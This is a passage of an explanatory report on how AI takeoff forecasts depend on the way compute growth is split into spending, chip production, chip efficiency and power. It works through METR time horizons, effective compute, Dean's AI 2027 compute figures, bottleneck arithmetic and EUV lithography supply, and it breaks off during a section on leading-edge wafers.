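# How Sensitive Takeoff Forecasts Are to the Decomposition of Compute Growth

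## What do these forecasts predict, and what part does compute play?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research, which includes writing and fixing code, running experiments, reading the results and choosing what to try next. AI companies already hand part of this work to agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Forecasters try to predict when AI will be able to do all of this research and how fast AI will improve after that. They call the period from automated AI research to AI far beyond human ability "takeoff".

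Interest in takeoff comes from a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and that research produces better AI. The loop speeds up or slows down depending on how hard the next improvement is to find. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that some economic models imply many years of progress at the current rate would happen in months.

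Computing power, or compute, enters the loop at several points. It is also the part forecasters can most easily quantify, because chips, factories and power stations are easier to count than good ideas.

### A date and a speed

A takeoff forecast first predicts when AI will reach a milestone. Two milestones are in common use, both from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that can replace all of a leading developer's human programmers. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has the research skill of the best human, so the developer no longer needs human researchers either. The two dates can be far apart, so comparing forecasts means little unless they refer to the same milestone.

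These dates have moved a good deal within 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected SAR in 2027 if no one deliberately slows development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

The second output is the speed of takeoff, which forecasters usually express as a length of time. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures the time from AC to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines ASI as an AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. With the settings that Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, thought most plausible in December 2025, takeoff had a 26% chance of lasting under a year and a 43%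 chance of lasting under three years. Some simulated takeoffs lasted months. In others the feedback loop weakened, and ASI was delayed until more compute became available.

Lifland then adjusted both outputs by judgement. Lifland moved the median date of AC from late 2030 to mid 2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model, and raised the chance of a takeoff under three years to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chipmaking.

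Compute affects the two outputs differently. The date depends on how much compute developers build up beforehand. A takeoff of a few months would run almost entirely on chips already in place, because new factories and power plants have long lead times (the delay between deciding to build them and being able to use them). If takeoff lasted several years, new capacity could arrive in time to matter.

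### How far automation has come

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and finds the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. METR stresses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon measures difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours or can do everything a person does in two hours.

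OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon on that chart had doubled about every four months, but by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and found that progress was still exponential on work whose results a computer can check. Models did less well on work that calls for judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

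OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeed at tasks that the company's researchers delegate to them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate with no human stepping in rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for the code that serves models to users. Part of the rise since March may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the same months.

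The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such company data with the benchmark trend. At 80% reliability, the horizons inferred from benchmark scores for the same models are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, while a researcher's request often relies on months of shared context. The gap still weakens any forecast that derives the date of automated research directly from the benchmark.

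A third kind of evidence concerns the effect on progress as a whole. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public result of METR's unusual access to Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That would make AI's own contribution a speed-up of about 1.7 times and leave a fifth of the gain to everything else, including extra compute. Outsiders cannot check this split because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

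### What researchers use compute for

Compute can mean a stock or a flow. The stock is the number of chips installed, which forecasters usually convert into H100-equivalents (H100e), units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The flow is the number of operations those chips perform in a year. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At a third of that speed, 100,000 H100e perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

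Confusing the two leads to errors about growth. If a developer with 100,000 H100e buys another 100,000 every year, its stock doubles in the first year, grows by half in the second and by a third in the third. The stock's growth rate falls even though purchases are constant. The compute used for a single training run can grow faster than the stock for a while, if the developer trains for longer or takes chips from other work.

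Research uses compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the models that a developer releases or uses itself. Experiment compute tests ideas, often in smaller runs that show whether a change to the method is worth adopting. Automation compute runs AI systems that do research. OpenAI's figures give some idea of the scale of automation compute. In October 2026, the median researcher there used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. Agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every day.

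All of these uses compete with one another and with paying customers for the same chips. A developer that runs more agents has fewer chips for the experiments those agents would run. The AI Futures Project expects the limited supply of experiment compute to become the main constraint on progress after coding is automated. Writing programs would then take almost no effort, and further gains in coding would matter less and less.

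### Effective compute and the law of software progress

Chips explain only part of the improvement in AI. Developers also learn to get more out of each operation, through better model designs, training methods and data. The forecasting models combine the two in one quantity, effective compute:

E = C × S

Here C is training compute, in operations, and S is software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each operation compared with a base year. If S has risen from 1 to 10, a training run today matches a base-year run that used ten times as much compute.

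Because E is a product, the growth rates of C and S add up when one counts them in orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year. With round numbers chosen for illustration:

4× a year in C (0.60 OOM) and 3× a year in S (0.48 OOM) give 12× a year in E (1.08 OOM).

The models need a rule for how S grows, and most take it from the economics of innovation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

The left side is the rate at which software efficiency improves, and R is research effort, which combines the work of human or AI researchers with experiment compute. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives a proportional growth rate of R / S^β. If β is 0, constant effort produces exponential growth at a constant rate. After S has risen tenfold, the same effort produces a tenth of the former growth rate if β is 1, and about a third if β is 0.5. To keep the growth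 rate constant, research effort has to grow by β OOMs for each OOM of software efficiency.

Compute therefore affects E both directly, through C, and indirectly, through the research effort that raises S. If compute growth in the example halves from 0.60 to 0.30 OOM a year and software progress continues at the same rate, E grows by 0.78 OOM a year. If research effort depends wholly on compute, software progress eventually halves too, and E grows by only 0.54 OOM a year. The actual growth rate should lie between these two, depending on how strongly research effort responds to compute, which has to be measured.

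The same law gives a simple picture of takeoff. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of S doubles the research effort because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(1−β), so progress speeds up without any new chips if β is below 1. If β is above 1, progress slows until more compute is added. The condition is stricter when AI researchers have to wait for the same chips to run experiments. If doubling their number adds only about 40% to effort for this reason, progress speeds up only if β is below 0.5.

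In the AI Futures Model, takeoff depends more on the quality of AI researchers than on their number. The most important skill is research taste, the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from them. Takeoff speeds up without new compute if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

### The models, and the question

Four models recur in this literature. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) estimates the effective compute needed for AI that matches humans, using the human brain as a guide, and assumes that AI gradually takes over research tasks as effective compute approaches that level. GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI (2025), uses a similar mechanism inside a model of the whole economy, where investors decide how much to spend on chips and research. The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025,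 projects the world's supply of AI chips, the leading companies' share of it and how they divide it among uses. The AI Futures Model estimates the effective compute that AC requires from trends in AI performance, originally METR's time horizon, and then projects progress from AC to ASI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on programmers' speed-up and on revenue.

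A sensitivity analysis shows how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. In the simplest version, the analyst changes one input and holds the others fixed. Suppose that automated research requires 5 OOMs more effective compute than developers have now. If effective compute grows by 1.08 OOMs a year, they get there in 4.6 years. At 0.78 OOMs a year it takes 6.4 years, and at 0.54 it takes 9.3. If the distance is only 2 OOMs, the times are 1.9, 2.6 and 3.7 years, so uncertainty about compute growth matters much less if the milestone is close. In a fuller version, the Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst draws all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, runs the model thousands of times and checks which inputs account for most of the spread in the results.

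Changes to the inputs have moved published dates by about a decade. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave a date of 2040. Compute and software then grew faster than those settings assumed, and with newer data the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Forecasts usually treat compute as a single trend that continues the growth of recent years. The AI Futures Project itself sees a significant chance that growth will slow soon, as developers reach limits on chip production, investment and energy. A single trend can be adjusted to include a slowdown, but it doesn't explain why the slowdown would start in a particular year. Modelling chip efficiency, factory output, capital and electricity separately might explain the timing, but it requires more assumptions. Would modelling them separately change the forecast date of automated research, or the speed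 of AI progress afterwards?

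## How can one compute trend be split into separate inputs?

Forecasters who extend a single compute trend can choose from several. Compute for the most notable AI models has grown 4.1× a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. The capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, according to a newer figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026). Over four years, these rates multiply compute by 283, 119 and 39.

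The rates differ because they measure different things. A developer's largest training run can grow faster than the world's stock of chips if the developer takes a larger share of the stock every year. The stock can also keep growing quickly for a while after sales growth slows. Sales growth did slow, and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the stock grew about 6× in 2023. To judge how long each of these rates can last, a forecaster has to separate the factors that multiply to produce it.

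### Three accounts of the same chips

Analysts break compute growth down in three ways, each of which multiplies a quantity by an efficiency:

- Money: new compute = capital expenditure (capex) × compute per dollar
- Chips: new compute = area of AI chips made × performance per unit of area
- Electricity: installed compute = power capacity × compute per watt

The electricity account covers the whole stock of chips, because old chips need power too, while the other two accounts cover additions to it. If additions grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock eventually grows at the same rate.

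*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the compute supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, gives figures for all three. The yearly rates below follow from its 2024 estimates and 2027 projections.

| Account | Quantity, 2024 to 2027 | Growth a year | Efficiency, 2024 to 2027 | Growth a year | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | AI data-centre spending, $270 billion to $1 trillion | 1.55× | Cost per H100e, $40,000 to $15,000 | 1.39× | 2.1× |
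| Chips | H100-sized chips made, 5.5 million to 25 million | 1.66× | Performance per area, 0.9 to 2.4 times the H100's | 1.39× | 2.3× |
| Electricity | AI data-centre power, 9 to 62 gigawatts | 1.90× | Power per H100e, 1,000 to 550 watts | 1.22× | 2.3× |

The products nearly match because all three accounts describe the same chips. The money figure is a little lower because the spending includes buildings and cooling, while the cost per H100e leaves them out. But the quantities grow at quite different rates. Power has to almost double every year while spending grows by about half, because chips improve more slowly per watt than per dollar. If each quantity could grow by no more than 1.5× a year, compute growth would barely change in the money account but would be limited to 1.8× a year in the electricity account.

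Each account is true by definition, so it can produce a forecast only when combined with evidence about its parts. Choosing one also means forecasting chip prices, often without noticing. Suppose that spending on chips stops growing. If compute per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, new compute grows 1.3× a year. But if factories still make 1.25× the chip area each year, and performance per area still improves by 1.35×, new compute grows 1.69× a year. The second forecast holds only if the price of a given area of chip falls by a fifth every year, whereas the first implies that it rises slightly. Lower profit margins could allow such price cuts for a few years, but not for decades.

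The money account also misses some of the recent growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising capex by about 70% a year and that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Together these imply 2.2× growth, but newly installed compute grew 2.7× in 2025. One likely reason is that companies moved more of their capex into AI servers. Dean expected Microsoft's share to rise from 55% to 70% that year and Amazon's from 33% to 48%, and a shift of either size would more than explain the difference. Such shifts can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100%.

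Agreement between the accounts is good evidence only when their data come from different places, and often they don't. Epoch AI estimates the power that AI chips draw by multiplying the number sold of each type by its rated power, so the electricity figure is really the chip figure in other units. OpenAI offers a better test, because it has disclosed its data-centre power and journalists have reported its cloud bill. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts each into H100e:

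- Power gives 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later.
- Spending gives 506,000 and 1.64 million.

The power and spending methods give similar results for 2025 but imply different growth over the year, 4.5× by power and 3.2× by spending. Epoch AI prefers the power method because the spending method has to convert annual spending into a year-end rate.

The choice of unit also matters. H100e measures a chip's peak operations per second, but memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, often limits how fast it can run a finished model. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while compute as usually measured grew 2.6×. H100e therefore suits training compute but can understate the growth of automation compute. Dean uses memory bandwidth instead to estimate how many AI researchers a developer could run.

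### From the world's chips to one developer's experiments

Takeoff models need to know how much compute a leading developer has for research, which is a fraction of a fraction of the world's supply:

research compute = world compute × the leading developer's share × the part of that share spent on research

Dean estimates all three terms. The forecast uses Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35× a year for performance per area and checks it against Nvidia's plans. Nvidia's Rubin chip was due to perform six times as many operations per second as the H100, with 2.4 times the chip area, so performance per area would improve 2.5× in three years, or 1.36× a year.

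To estimate growth in the area of chips made, Dean compares three stages of manufacture: processing silicon wafers, making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors. Wafers looked plentiful, because in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the company that makes most advanced chips. Packaging and HBM were therefore the binding constraints, the inputs that limit total growth even if the others expand. Dean expected the raw capacity of each to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gave about 1.65× a year. The manufacturers' own projections were about 1.6×. Dean's optimistic and pessimistic adjustments nearly cancelled out, so the result depends heavily on those projections.

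Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives 2.23, which Dean rounds to 2.25× annual growth in the world's AI compute. The leading company's share of that compute grows 1.5× a year, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. Its compute therefore grows about 3.4× a year, or roughly 40× in three years.

Measured in OOMs, about a third of the leader's compute growth comes from its rising share, two-fifths from chip production and a quarter from chip efficiency. If the share stops rising, growth drops from 3.4× to 2.25× a year. Dean also expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25× a year after 2027. With both changes, the leader's compute grows only 1.7× a year, a drop that forecasters could not predict from the 3.4× trend alone.

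In the forecast, the share of the world's AI compute that goes to the AI development efforts of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China rises from 19% at the end of 2024 to 66% three years later. Some of the rise comes from companies shifting their own compute, as when Google goes from using about 30% of its AI compute to develop advanced AI to using 90%. The developers' combined share could then grow by only about half before reaching 100%, though one of them could still gain at the others' expense.

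The research term has the least evidence behind it. Dean, who calls this part of the forecast a best guess, puts research experiments at 4% of the leading company's compute in 2024 and 35% at the end of 2027. As the company's total grows 60-fold, from 250,000 H100e to 15 million, experiment compute grows more than 500-fold, from 10,000 H100e to about 5 million, which is over 6× a year. But the share rises in the scenario because AI has already automated much of the research work, and developers then need more experiments to make full use of it. Using that rise to forecast when research will be automated would therefore be circular.

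Evidence from the companies suggests that the experiment share started higher. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's 2025 compute about evenly between running models for users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024 the R&D share was higher, and most of it went to research and experiments, not final training runs. By that count, experiments used more than a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2024, compared with Dean's 4%. Part of the difference probably comes from classification, since trial training runs can count as either training or experiments. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, the experiment share could rise at most fourfold from its 2024 level, not ninefold.

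Anthropic also has little room to raise the share of its compute spending that goes to R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that R&D took more than half of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, so its share cannot double. Serving customers took less than a third.

### How long a developer can outgrow the world

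OpenAI's compute has grown faster than the world's stock because its share has risen. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, a 17-fold increase in two years. Power grew 9.5-fold, and the rest came from more efficient chips. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025.

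A developer can't keep outgrowing the world forever. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute, close to its estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. More generally, the share reaches 100% after T years, where

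T = ln(1/s) / ln(d/w)

Here s is the starting share, d is the developers' yearly growth factor and w is the world's. The illustration gives 5.6 years, but the developers' growth has to slow before then. If they held more than 75% of the world's compute, they could not quadruple it in a year in which the world's stock only tripled, even if they took every chip.

After that, their compute can grow no faster than the world's. A developer gains 0.60 orders of magnitude a year if its compute grows 4× a year, 0.48 at 3×, and 0.40 at 2.5×.

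The timing is sensitive to the inputs because it depends on a small difference between two growth rates, neither of which is known precisely. If the world's stock grows 2.5× a year, in line with recent sales, the two developers run out of room in 3.4 years. The date also comes sooner if all five of the largest developers grow at 4× a year, even with the world at 3×. By Epoch AI's median estimates, those five used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 38% of the roughly 16 million then in operation, which leaves room for a little over three years. If the two developers' compute grew only 3.2× a year, the rate that OpenAI's cloud spending implies for 2025, and the world's stock grew 3×, the room would last more than twenty years.

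The gap appears to have persisted. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. How much compute this spending buys is less certain, because rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026.

Demand from the leading developers could also speed up growth in the world's compute. While they hold a fifth of it, they can expand by renting chips that others would have used, but once they hold most of it, they can expand quickly only if the whole industry does. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4× growth a year at that point would require total AI capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

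### When growth needs every input

An extrapolated trend has no upper limit. If compute grew 2.5× last year, the forecast has it growing 2.5× every year after that. Splitting the trend into separate inputs adds a limit if a developer needs all of them. A company with power for one million chips gains nothing from a second million, however cheap they are, so the slowest-growing input limits how fast compute can grow.

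A teaching calculator from Stanford applies this rule in its simplest form. It takes growth rates of 45% a year for chip production, 35% for networks, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, and picks the lowest, 15%, although the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The mistake is comparing quantities in different units. A gigawatt supports more compute every year as chips become more efficient, and total memory bandwidth grows with both the number of chips and the bandwidth of each one. Slow growth in an input also doesn't limit compute while that input has spare capacity, as wafers did in Dean's forecast. A sound version of the rule converts every input into the H100e it could support in a given year, then takes the lowest. The calculator's notes call it a toy and warn that the inputs depend on one another.

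A hypothetical example can illustrate how much difference the rule makes. Suppose that chips, money and electricity could each support compute growth of 2.5× a year, as a median estimate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the natural logarithm of the growth factor. Each limit then has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 1.85× and 3.4×.

If the limits are independent, the chance that all three exceed 2.5× is only one in eight. The lowest of three draws from a normal distribution lies on average 0.846 standard deviations below the middle, so

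ln(growth) = ln(2.5) − 0.846 × 0.3 = 0.66

and compute typically grows about 1.94× a year. Over four years that comes to 14×, against 39× for the single trend. The shortfall is 0.44 OOM, and it appears even though the forecaster was not pessimistic about any one input.

The result assumes that the limits are independent, but real limits tend to move together. For example, higher AI revenue would help pay for chips, factories and power stations at once. If every pair of limits has a correlation of ρ, the gap below the median is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so it disappears when ρ = 1.

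Substitution between inputs also raises compute growth. Suppose that chips remain essential but a data centre can run on either grid power or its own generators, and that these are the three limits. Compute then grows at the rate of chips or of the faster-growing power source, whichever is slower, and the median rate rises to 2.3×. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when the slowest-growing input alone determines growth. If the elasticity is one and the inputs have equal weight, compute grows at the geometric average of the three rates, and the median returns to 2.5×.

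The 14× figure also depends on how long a shortage lasts. It assumes that an input that grows slowly in one year grows slowly in all four. If each year's growth is instead drawn independently and unused capacity carries over, good years make up for some of the bad ones.

| Assumption | Typical growth a year | Over four years |
|---|---|---|
| One trend | 2.50× | 39× |
| Three independent limits | 1.94× | 14× |
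| Three limits, correlation 0.5 | 2.09× | 19× |
| Three limits, correlation 0.8 | 2.23× | 25× |
| Independent limits, new draw every year, spare capacity carried over | 2.20× | 23× |
| One essential input, and a choice between two others | 2.30× | 28× |

If the 2.5× is compute's past growth rate, it already reflects whichever input was scarcest at the time, while the other inputs grew only as fast as needed. Treating each input's past growth as its limit and then taking the lowest would count the same bottleneck twice. For the lowest of three independent limits with this spread to be 2.5×, each would need a median of about 3.2×. A model with separate inputs therefore needs evidence of how fast each input could grow, such as factory plans or the queue for grid connections, because past growth rates alone will make it too pessimistic.

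### The case for keeping one trend

That kind of evidence is hard to get, which is one reason to leave the trend whole, since each extra input adds another guess. If all three of the growth factors in the *AI 2027* forecast were 10% too low, the leader's compute would actually grow 4.4× a year, and if all three were 10% too high, 2.4×. After three years, the leader's compute would differ sixfold between the two cases. Errors in different directions would partly cancel. A trend fitted to total compute avoids the problem because it doesn't require knowing how the total divides.

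METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) argues for using fewer parameters. Its model has 8, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, because complex models can be more accurate but are also more sensitive to their assumptions and more likely to overfit. One parameter of the AI Futures Model, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This example shows that modeling compute in more detail may add little precision to a date that another unknown can shift by two decades. It doesn't show that splitting compute does harm, since the parameter has nothing to do with compute.

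The other argument is the trend's long record. Training compute has grown 4.1× a year since 2010, even as chips, methods and the companies doing the training changed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that systems grew to more than 100,000 chips, with hardware costs in the billions of dollars and the power demand of a medium-sized city. Someone who had listed the obstacles early in that period could easily have predicted a slowdown, but none came, because people work to remove a bottleneck once it becomes expensive.

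Much of that growth, however, came from developers taking larger shares of the world's chip production and of their backers' budgets. Both shares started tiny, but they can't keep rising indefinitely. The trend can look steady until the year a share stops rising, so it is most reliable for forecasts that end before then. The leading developers' share of compute may be able to keep rising for three to six years from the end of 2025.

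Epoch AI's *AI 2030* assumes that compute keeps to its trend, examines what that would require of investment, data, hardware and energy, and concludes that each could keep up until 2030. This is a useful test, but it is easier to show that each input could keep up than that all of them will. If each had an 80% chance of keeping up, the chance that all four did would be 41% if they were independent, and 80% only if they always succeeded or failed together.

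## How fast can chips improve, and how many can be made?

Chip factories and their suppliers publish enough about their plans to show how fast the supply of chips could grow, regardless of the past trend. For the years to 2027, Dean uses growth rates of 1.65× for the area of AI chips made and 1.35× for performance per area. The first rate now looks much less secure, because AI companies have begun to compete with phone makers for the most advanced production lines.

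### Efficiency per dollar, per watt and per area

The newest rate is for performance per dollar, which has grown 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI divides the total peak performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. Nvidia's GB300 offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, which is also growth of 49% a year.

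Performance per dollar improved in spurts. From early 2023 to mid 2024, it rose by only 6% a year, as buyers kept ordering the H100. Chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, because buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. A growth rate fitted to one or two years therefore mostly reflects where those years fall in the product cycle.

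The new rate also narrows a gap in the money account, where capex growth and a 30% annual gain per dollar implied 2.2× growth, short of the 2.7× growth in newly installed compute. At the new rate, which is 45% before adjusting for inflation, the same capex implies 2.5×. That leaves a much smaller gap for companies' shift of capex towards AI servers to explain.

The evidence on electricity is older. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that performance per watt grew 40% a year for leading chips up to the H100. For performance per area, the best available rate is still Dean's 1.35× a year, which comes from a historical trend that Epoch AI measured. That rate may be too high. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives a doubling time that also works out to 1.35× a year, but for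 whole chips, which have grown larger. If Dean's rate comes from that trend, performance per area has grown more slowly. Nvidia's plans for its Rubin chip are better support for the figure, since they imply growth of 1.36× a year per area since the H100.

### Which gains can continue

Smaller transistors contribute most. Dean attributes Rubin's advantage over Blackwell to a 1.7× gain from moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process (N3), 1.2× from a larger die (the piece of silicon that holds the circuits), and 1.1× from everything else. About two-thirds of the improvement on a logarithmic scale therefore comes from the new process. Blackwell used nearly the same process as the H100, and it performed 2.5 times as many operations on about twice the area, a gain of only 1.25× per unit of area. The 1.35× trend can continue only if AI chips keep moving to new processes on schedule.

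Larger dies make each chip faster but don't improve performance per area. On a logarithmic scale, extra silicon accounts for about half of Rubin's improvement over the H100. A single die can't grow much more, because the H100's was already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, so designers now join several dies in one package. TSMC predicts that a package will hold 48 times as many computing transistors in 2029 as in 2024, according to a press report quoted in Parekh's *AI: Yet another AI Chip Bottleneck in Asia*. Transistor density can't rise nearly that fast, so most of the increase has to come from putting more silicon in each package, which uses more wafers, the discs on which factories make chips.

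Developers have also gained speed by using less precise numbers, and Epoch AI notes that they have been moving to formats with fewer bits as hardware for those formats arrives. Halving the bits lets a chip do roughly twice as many operations and halves the memory each number needs. Epoch AI's performance measure multiplies operations by bits, so its 49% trend excludes this gain, and actual training can speed up more. But the gain is limited, because going from 16 bits to 4 takes only two halvings and models tend to lose accuracy below 4 bits.

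Some of the apparent gain from designing chips for AI comes from a difference in profit margins. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e, a chip built only for AI, gave 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at a sale price that includes Nvidia's margin. As developers switch to chips like Google's, average performance per dollar rises even if the technology doesn't improve. The switch is under way. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of TPU compute doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. The switch can lower the price of compute only once, and it doesn't reduce the amount of silicon that compute requires.

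### Peak and useful operations

H100e counts peak operations, but a chip's arithmetic circuits are often idle, because the numbers they need have to arrive from memory first. A chip's actual speed is the lower of two limits:

operations per second = min(peak rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte read)

Running a finished model often hits the second limit. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads all of the model's parameters. An H100's memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so the chip can read a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters 48 times a second and write at most 48 tokens a second for one user. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so writing 48 tokens a second uses less than 1% of the H100's peak rate. Serving many users at once helps because they share each reading of the parameters,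 but the chip would need about 150 users to approach its peak. It also has to store and read every user's conversation.

Comparing Nvidia's H200 with its H100 comes close to isolating the effect of memory. The two chips have the same processor and peak rate, so they count equally in H100e, but the H200 has more and faster memory. It runs a 70-billion-parameter model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing.

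Peak operations overstate useful compute, and the error grows whenever memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. Recently memory has been catching up, so capacity for running agents has grown faster than peak operations. This comparison uses an index from *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026), which rates chips on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. The faster growth can't last, because faster memory stops helping once arithmetic is the slower part again. It also depends on a supply of memory that has since become scarce.

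### Lithography machines

Factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes in volume. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated a ceiling on AI chip production from the number of these machines.

A gigawatt of data centres filled with Rubin chips needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 wafers from the older 5-nanometre process and 170,000 memory wafers. Each N3 wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which comes to 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers raise the total to about 2 million. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it can do roughly 590,000 passes a year. Making a gigawatt of new chips each year therefore takes about 3.5 machines.

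Patel estimated that ASML could make about 70 machines in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. With the 250 to 300 already in factories, the total would be about 700. If all of them were used for AI, they could produce enough chips each year for 200 gigawatts of data centres.

ASML's plans now look more ambitious than that. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. If those percentages apply to EUV machines, ASML would make about 118 of them in 2028. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), even this expansion would not fully meet demand, and ASML is looking for ways to expand further. Customers are already trying to secure orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter,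 vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

Chip production depends on the number of machines in use, which grows more slowly than ASML's output. On the faster plan, that number would rise from about 345 at the end of 2026 to about 550 two years later, or 27% a year. On Patel's original figures, it would grow about 20% a year to 2030. Patel deliberately left out the fact that newer machines also work faster, so the real ceiling on chip production is somewhat higher.

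The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt, so money is not the obstacle. Patel blames the suppliers' caution after past booms and busts, and the time needed to expand production of parts such as the light source and lenses. If demand convinced those suppliers to expand early enough, the ceiling for 2030 could rise, but by less with each year of delay.

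### Leading-edge wafers

Dean expected wafers to stay plentiful until the end of 2027, because even if AI's use of them doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of TSMC's total 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity by then. The argument held up through 2025. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's supply of 3-to-5-nanometre wafers, but more than 90% of its advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

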